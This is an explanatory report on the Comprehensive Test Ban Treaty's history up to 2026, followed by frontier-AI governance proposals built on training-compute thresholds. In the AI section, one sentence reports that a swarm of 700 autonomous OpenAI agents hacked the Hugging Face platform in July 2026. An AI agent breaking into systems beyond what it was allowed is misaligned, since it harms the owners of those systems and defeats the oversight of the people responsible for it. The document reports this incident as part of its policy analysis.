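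At a meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, answered that her country was no longer a colony. Clinton persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but the new instructions reached Geneva too late to matter. Ramaker's next draft dropped the link to monitoring stations. Instead, it required ratification by every state that belonged to the newly enlarged Conference on Disarmament, took part in its work and had nuclear reactors. It named 44, including India, Israel and Pakistan. If the treaty is still not in force after three years, states that have ratified can hold a conference to encourage the others, but they cannot waive the requirement.

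George Perkovich, an American specialist on Indian nuclear policy, wrote to the negotiators in early June to warn that making the treaty depend on India would be self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign. Ghose said in July that countries that insisted on naming India did not want the treaty to enter into force.

The American alternative would have failed too, because it also required every nuclear power to ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Australia and Japan had suggested requiring only a set number of ratifications, which would have kept any single country from blocking the treaty. Two draft treaties of February 1996 would also have prevented this. Iran's draft required ratification by 65 of 68 listed states. Australia's required ratification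 by a longer list of states than the five nuclear powers, but let a conference waive the requirement after two years.

### Getting past India's veto

India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954. In January 1996 it said it would accept a ban only if all members committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, a condition the nuclear powers were certain to refuse. India argued that without such a commitment the treaty would freeze an unequal situation, in which five countries kept arsenals they had already tested. It had the same objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had just become permanent.

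India also wanted to keep its own options open. In late 1995 American intelligence saw what looked like preparations for a test in Rajasthan. Vajpayee became prime minister in May 1996 and, according to later reports, authorised tests immediately, but he lost a confidence vote before they could take place. Other non-aligned delegations grew sceptical when India would not help them strengthen the treaty's language on disarmament. The demand for a timetable may have been sincere, but it also gave India a domestically popular reason to refuse the treaty.

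China carried out its last test on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day. In August India blocked the treaty in Geneva, where every member of the conference had a veto. With Iran's support, it also blocked a report on the negotiations, even though the report did not contain the treaty text. On 22 August, just before the meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador ended a speech of thanks by asking for the draft treaty to be issued as an official conference document, and the president agreed before anyone objected.

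Australia then took that document to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. With 127 states as co-sponsors, nobody could expect to amend it. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Ghose told the Assembly that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later." Going to the Assembly got the treaty past India's veto in Geneva, but India remained on the list of 44.

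Clinton signed first, on 24 September, with the pen that Kennedy had used for the Limited Test Ban. More than 70 countries signed within a week, including all five nuclear powers and Israel. Pakistan had voted for the treaty but said it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed. Other governments understood this to mean that it would not sign until India signed.

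## 1996–2026: a treaty mostly observed but never in force

Thirty years after governments began signing it, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not legally binding. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. By October, 188 states had signed. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

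Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly set off nuclear explosions since September 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). No state that signed the treaty has admitted to a test since September 1996, though the US government accuses Russia and China of small secret ones.

### The tests of 1998

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who had reportedly authorised tests in 1996 before losing office, became prime minister of India again in March 1998. On 11 May India set off three devices at once in the Rajasthan desert, and announced two smaller explosions two days later. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May.

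Foreign seismologists estimated the combined yield of India's first round of tests at less than half of what India had announced. Indian scientists replied that the foreigners had misjudged the local rock. Soviet officials had made the same argument in the 1980s, but they wanted their tests to look smaller, while India wanted its tests to look bigger. Seismic stations recorded no signal from the two tests in the second round, which India said were both under a kiloton.

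India tested within two years, although the British ambassador had expected the 44-state rule to isolate it. Pakistan followed 17 days later. Neither country broke a treaty it had signed. The United States imposed sanctions on both but lifted most of them by the end of 2001. Both governments declared moratoria after their tests and have kept to them.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. When Democrats protested in the autumn of 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then found they were far short of a two-thirds majority. Clinton asked for a delay and 62 senators supported one, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with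 48 votes in favour, 19 short of the 67 needed, and 51 against. Only four Republicans voted for it.

Opponents made a serious case on verification. The monitoring network's designers had aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton, but a government might hide a larger one by muffling it in a cavity, a technique called decoupling. Paul Robinson had negotiated with the Soviet Union over the joint experiments of 1988 and now ran the Sandia weapons laboratory. He warned senators that if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while other countries tested up to the limit of detection, those countries would learn things it could not.

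Supporters answered that the United States had to watch for small tests whether or not it ratified the treaty. They said ratifying would help make on-site inspections possible, and that the United States would give up little because it had already stopped testing. They also doubted that tests small enough to escape detection could change the military balance much.

The opponents' best-known witness on reliability was James Schlesinger. As defence secretary in 1974, he had thought that even a complete halt to testing would not severely damage the United States. In 1999 he argued that confidence in the weapons would decline as they aged and as the people who had tested them retired. The laboratory directors said that stockpile stewardship, the programme to maintain weapons without testing, was going well but was still years from being proven. Clinton had promised the laboratories money in 1995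 partly to win their support, but their testimony was too cautious to persuade many doubtful senators. Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed the treaty. He and other supporters relied on Clinton's promise to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a key weapon.

The two sides also disagreed about what the treaty prohibits, because the text does not define a nuclear explosion. Opponents feared that Russia would read it as permitting tests with tiny nuclear yields, while American lawyers held their own laboratories to zero yield. The administration pointed to the negotiating record, in which all five nuclear powers had accepted a ban on explosions of any size, though such a record is easier to reinterpret than a definition in the treaty.

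The reliability argument has held up worst, since the established nuclear powers have maintained their arsenals without testing. The record on verification is mixed. The monitoring network now performs better than its designers promised, but the United States has accused China of explosions too small for it to identify. The Senate vote was not the only obstacle to on-site inspections, because the treaty could not enter into force until India, Pakistan and North Korea ratified it too. But the vote gave other governments a reason to wait. China has never ratified, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it later withdrew its own ratification.

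### What the network recorded in North Korea

North Korea tested in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. The monitoring network detected all six, including the first, when many stations were not yet in place. Most analysts put that test below one kiloton. The seismic magnitudes rose from about 4 in 2006 to about 6 in 2017.

*Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), by the Norwegian institute NORSAR, estimated the last test's magnitude at 5.8 and its yield at 120 kilotons. Estimating the yield was much harder than detecting the explosion. Under the two formulas from the dispute over Soviet tests, a magnitude of 5.8 converts to about 210 kilotons in Nevada rock and about 63 in Kazakhstan. Later estimates for the North Korean test, based on a higher magnitude, reached about 250 kilotons.

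Radioactive gas gave less consistent evidence. A station in Canada picked up xenon after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the 2013 test. In 2009 the network found none that it could link to the explosion. Nobody had much doubt about what had happened, because the tremors were strong and came from a known test site, and the North Korean government announced its tests. A smaller explosion that a government denied would be far harder to prove.

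### Russia's withdrawal

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected it. In October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia could "mirror" the American position, and on 2 November he signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations and said it would test only if the United States did.

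The law had little immediate effect, since a treaty that is not in force does not bind the states that have ratified it. But it added a ninth state to the eight whose ratifications were missing, and it showed that ratification can be reversed. Until then, supporters could expect that list to get shorter.

### "On an equal basis"

In late October 2025 Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.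 The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

Putin replied on 5 November that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a nuclear test (Taisiya Zakharova, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, Russian state television, 2026). In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. It added that Russia was still observing its own moratorium (RT, *Захарова*, 2026).

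### A small tremor near Lop Nur

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Geneva disarmament conference that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had prepared for explosions with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang.

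On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the explosion took place at 9:18 Greenwich time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. He relied on data from a seismic station in Kazakhstan and said that the signal looked like neither an earthquake nor a mining blast. Dengler (2026), in *Not My Fault*, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's documented tests of the 1990s. Even the weakest of those shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as a magnitude 2.75 event would.

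The treaty organisation made two statements that can seem to conflict. In the first, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. After Yeaw named the minute, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data alone could not show what had caused them.

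Two jolts in quick succession can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains. The coordinates Floyd published are almost 60 kilometres apart. If they are accurate, the second jolt cannot have been the collapse of a cavity left by the first. But it is more likely that the signals were too weak to locate well.

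NORSAR also detected a small signal from the region at 9:18 but could not locate its source precisely. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

Independent analysts found little more. Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College told NPR (2026) that he saw no sign in public seismic data of an explosion near the test site. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in one of those tunnels without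 leaving anything visible from above.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings again by comparing them with the waveforms of 76 known events in the region. This method can reveal signals about ten times weaker than those found by standard software, which looks for a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. The search covered three days and found 30 small events, only one of which was in the official bulletin. Two-thirds occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, and most were in places already known for earthquakes or industry. Kitov thinks that mining and other industrial work probably caused most of them. No analyst had reviewed these automatic results.

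The possible yield depends on how well a cavity muffled the explosion. With no muffling, the Kazakhstan formula gives about 5 tons for a magnitude of 2.75. This is a rough extrapolation, since seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions at another site, but it broadly agrees with the 9-ton chemical blasts of 1987, which had magnitudes of about 3.1.

| Assumed setting | Reduction in signal | Yield implied by magnitude 2.75 |
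|---|---|---|
| Device packed tightly in rock | none | about 5 tons |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | about 30 to 50 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | about 110 to 220 tons |
| Large cavity in salt, as in the American Sterling test | 70 times | about 380 tons |

Kitov's reduction for tunnels comes from trials with chemical explosives, and Liang's range for hard rock comes from the National Research Council. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang reports that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, which makes the figure for salt the least likely of the four. DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" referred to tests that China was preparing, and the US government has not published a yield for the explosion it alleges.

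Explosions of this size would have some military value. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's assessment, tests below 100 tons could help with warhead safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could let designers improve implosion designs and check some untested ones.

China called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext for its own tests. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd's first statement in his country's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). China also asked the United States to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium.

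The public evidence is a weak seismic signal that could have come from a small explosion or several other causes, so it does not establish that China tested. The US government may know more. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, told NPR that secret intelligence might support the charge and that the charge was consistent with years of activity at Lop Nur. Yeaw would not say whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

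### Why nobody can inspect

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle disputes of this kind, but only once it is in force. Until then, there is no Executive Council to vote on a request, and China has no duty to admit inspectors. Governments also supply data to the monitoring network voluntarily. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that the State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked the treaty organisation's access to its seismic sensors.

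An inspection might not have settled the matter anyway. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so one inspection could not have covered both positions Floyd gave. Inspectors would also have had to arrive quickly to find the most useful gases, such as xenon-133, half of which decays every five days. More than six years later, they would probably have to find the right tunnel and drill for debris.

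The monitoring network is nearly complete, with 307 of its 337 planned stations and laboratories certified by February 2026. However, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the network's work.

The United States is also trying to improve its own detection methods. In an experiment on 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives and released tracer substances in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. Researchers measured ground motion, low-pitched sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas, and will use the results to correct their computer models of decoupled explosions. Better models may help analysts recognise a hidden test, but they won't help persuade other governments if the recordings stay secret, as American yield estimates did in the 1980s.

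### Whether to test again

The official American argument for testing is about parity. "We're not going to remain at an intolerable disadvantage," Yeaw said in February, as quoted in Gondola's *Seismic Data Suggests Hidden Chinese Nuclear Test In 2020*, which drew on The Washington Post. If Russia and China conduct small tests that nobody can prove, they gain knowledge that the United States denies itself, as Robinson warned in 1999. The National Research Council's list of uses for small tests gives the argument some weight. But the argument depends on the accusations being true, and at most it would justify equally small American tests.

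Most specialists who have commented think that the United States would lose by resuming testing. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that they agreed other countries would respond with full tests of their own and use them to catch up. By the usual count, the United States has carried out 1,054 tests and China 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more than American ones from each new test. Rodgers and Bermudez also point to the expense of the earlier programme and the harm it did to people and the environment.

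The same gap in experience gives China a stronger motive to cheat, so the American suspicion is not absurd. But China could learn only a limited amount from secret tests, because they would have to be small to avoid detection. If the United States tested openly, China could do the same and try new designs at full yield. Even an American government convinced that China tested in 2020 would therefore have good reason not to test in response.

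In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, predicts a "chain reaction" of tests by other states and further damage to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kimball has campaigned for the ban for decades and is not neutral, but his prediction has some historical support. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did in 1961, and Pakistan tested about two weeks after India in 1998.

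### Visits, definitions and a new threshold

In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups suggested that the nuclear powers open their old test sites to one another while the treaty was not in force. Some governments dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. A nearby detector could show whether a self-sustaining chain reaction had started, which a distant seismograph cannot do.

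The United States and China have begun to discuss something similar. In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of confidential talks about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. The following month, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reported that Chinese officials were the first to suggest reciprocal visits. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state-media summary of the same reporting, said that the two sides discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and that the Americans were also willing to discuss test sites. The talks were preliminary, and China still refused any discussion that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

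Such visits would be easier to agree on than inspections because each host would choose what to show, but they would reveal little about a disputed event for the same reason. They could still build working contacts between the laboratories, as the joint experiments of 1988 did. China's interest is notable because it tried to make inspections harder to approve in 1996.

Rodgers and Bermudez also want the five nuclear powers to agree on a definition of a nuclear test. Kimball and Liang argue that the five already share one, since all understand the treaty to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction. Both positions are reasonable, because the governments have accepted the principle but have no agreed way to tell whether an experiment produced such a reaction.

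As a fallback, Rodgers and Bermudez propose permitting tests below about 500 tons under open monitoring. The Pentagon asked for the same threshold in 1995, and the objections raised then about weapon design and verification still apply. Monitors would also have to measure yields near the limit, a task that led to a decade of accusations under the Threshold Treaty. Such an agreement would also legalise the kind of testing that the United States accuses China of preparing.

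### Why most states have not tested

Public disapproval has some effect. Russia and China deny the American charges, although they could argue that an unratified treaty leaves them free to test. Denial makes sense only if they expect an admission to harm them. But disapproval did not stop India, which tested 20 months after 158 countries had voted for the treaty, or North Korea, which tested six times.

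Computer simulation and records of past tests explain American, Russian, British and French restraint fairly well. These governments can maintain their weapons without explosions, and their laboratories receive money for doing so. The explanation is weaker for India and Pakistan, which have run few tests and would learn much from further ones. India did not test again even after K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run its 1998 tests, said publicly in 2009 that the country's hydrogen bomb had not worked properly.

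India's restraint seems to owe more to what it would lose by testing than to the treaty, which it still refuses to sign. In 2008 a group of supplier countries exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after it repeated its promise not to test. Under American law, nuclear cooperation with India would end if it tested again. A new Indian test would also give Pakistan and China a reason to resume testing.

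Fear of starting a new round of tests is the explanation for restraint that fits the most cases, including the statements of governments that could test at short notice. Putin has promised to test only if others do, and Trump has asked only for equality. This restraint does not need a treaty in force. The moratoria of the early 1990s began before the Comprehensive Test Ban existed, so the treaty cannot fully explain them. The treaty's monitoring network makes them safer, though, because each government can be confident that nobody else is conducting large tests.

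That confidence is missing for explosions below about 500 tons, and a government that believes its rivals are cheating may decide that the condition for its own restraint no longer holds. In remarks published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball told a Russian forum in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume nuclear explosions. He believed that the White House was still studying how to do so.

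## 2023–2026: limits proposed and agreed for frontier AI

By December 2026, governments had not agreed on any international limit on training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to the American government, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Some jurisdictions had written stricter rules into law, and researchers had proposed others.

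Many of these rules and proposals depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A company cannot easily improvise a project of that size, so governments can set a compute threshold and impose duties on developers whose models exceed it.

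### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that they had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The governments held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two leaders approved a channel for such incidents at their Washington summit a few days later, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

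The governments have not said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese government network instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected the US government.

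*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports analysts' views of the American proposal. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that an alert system could work without much trust, because the two countries need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that it was easily achievable, but he expected it to do little to slow competition between companies and doubted that the governments would use it effectively. Earlier channels have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

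The next session was due in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Bessent instead expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models, as he said in a speech before the Shenzhen summit, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

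Few results have been published. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety but mentions no result from the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. He suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. None of these accounts mentions an agreed definition of an incident or a testing standard, or confirms that the AI officials held a separate meeting.

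### Human control of military AI

The Shenzhen meeting also produced a statement on weapons, although only the American side has described it. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, a much narrower category that would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

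Xinhua reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but its report does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. In a clearer statement in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

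Either promise would be hard to check, because the human approval takes place inside a military command. Even in its broader form, the 2026 pledge would not limit how capable a model either country could train.

### The White House Accord

The US government has obtained voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

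Under the accord, the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they have the standards those auditors will presumably apply. This may only be a scheduling issue. Outside auditors could give the public information that companies now keep private, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on training. Trump has also said he opposes strong regulation of AI and will not allow it.

### Laws that attach duties to compute

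Biden set the first important American compute threshold in an executive order in October 2023. Companies that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government about the training run, their security measures and the results of safety tests. They also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 H100 chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

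The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", although the developer can present evidence that it does not. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

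California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could build trust and a legal framework while cooperation at the federal level moved slowly. The law could give diplomats a working definition of a reportable incident, but California cannot bind China or make foreign policy for the United States.

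Both laws require testing or disclosure above the threshold, but a company that complies can train a model of any size.

### Declaring large training runs in advance

As a modest next step, governments could tell each other about large training runs before they start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how advanced AI could escape human control, includes this in its plan for reaching a stricter agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of the plan proposes that the United States and China do this and also periodically share information about their most consequential models and the hardware behind them.

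Biden's order and the European law show that companies can report planned training runs to a regulator. Reporting them to a rival government is harder, because the date and size of a run could reveal a company's commercial plans. Declarations would also mean little unless each government could detect the other's undeclared runs. Even so, they would establish a shared unit of measurement and give each government some practice in checking the other's figures. Neither the American nor the Chinese public account of the dialogue lists advance declaration as a topic.

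### A treaty with audits above a threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Members would agree on a compute threshold, and developers wanting to exceed it would have to accept audits of their models, information security and the way they run their companies. Government AI safety institutes, working as an international network, would oversee the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

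Under this proposal, training above the threshold could continue as long as the auditors were satisfied. That makes the treaty easier to accept than a ban, but it also leaves the hardest decision to the auditors. They would need a reliable way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and the authority to stop a company that had already spent heavily on a model.

Scholefield and colleagues favour starting with measures that governments could adopt immediately, within a framework they could revise as research advances. Their proposed treaty would therefore require one substantial commitment at the start, the power to pause, and leave many of the technical rules for later.

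### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The broadest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team. It would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The team believes that building such AI with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt.

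The draft sorts training runs into three tiers by how much computation they use. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report their code, data and planned compute to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, except for certain specialised runs, such as those for medicine, that the technical body could authorise. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training (further training of an existing model), probably because adding new abilities to a capable model can take much less computation than building it did.

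| Training compute | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²² FLOP | MIRI: inspectors approve and monitor the run | Proposed |
| Over 10²³ FLOP | MIRI: ban on further training of an existing model | Proposed |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI: ban on training | Proposed |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | European Union: notification, testing and incident reports | In force |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | California: incident reports, and published safety plans from large companies | In force |
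| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Biden's order: reports on planned training and safety tests | Revoked in 2025 |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a level developers had passed long before MIRI published its draft. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 there were about 30. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low cost, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The 150-kiloton cap of 1974 let most nuclear tests continue, but this limit would stop training that AI companies do routinely, though people could still use existing models.

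Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable each year. The technical body could therefore change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Its director could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days without their approval. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient or help developers avoid detection.

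To enforce the training limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to move to a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that many, so the rule would exempt nearly all home computers. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that should be monitored, but would need years to complete a banned one. Several hidden clusters working together would be faster, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

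A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. Members could request inspections at short notice and would continue to use their own intelligence services. A member could leave after a year's notice. The most contentious article would allow sanctions against a government or group that tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

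The notes to the draft cite earlier arms agreements, including the Threshold Treaty of 1974. A related draft treaty cites the nuclear test bans as a precedent for its limit on training. Daley has examined that comparison in detail.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge major drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might abuse some of the new powers. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their argument depends on the claim that continuing the race is worse. A government that puts the chance of extinction far below 10 per cent, or expects researchers to solve the safety problem in time, has much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

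### MIRI's staged path

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It describes a path with several stages:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking AI chips and research at home, and they fund early work on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most consequential models and give notice of major training runs.
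3. They negotiate limits on training and test the methods for checking them together.
4. They turn these commitments into an international agreement, and other countries join.

The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have taken that step without making the promise in the first stage. The Shenzhen statement on military AI does not replace that promise, because a human could still order a cyberattack on a power station.

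MIRI treats small steps as a likely route to a ban, a route that depends on early stages leading to later ones. But Scher and colleagues also worry that delay would make a ban harder to verify, because chips may spread and their supply chain may become less concentrated. They want a complete text ready in case a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes governments willing to take one large step.

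Others in the debate have more limited plans. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks the US-China dialogue will produce substantive results only after the two sides build trust, and that it could later take up more sensitive subjects such as AI weapons. Sun, by contrast, thinks the alert channel can be set up before there is trust. Neither explains how these steps would lead to a cap on training.

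### The objection that only America would comply

Dodge and Hochberg reject limits on frontier AI because they think China would cheat and an agreement would in practice bind only the United States.

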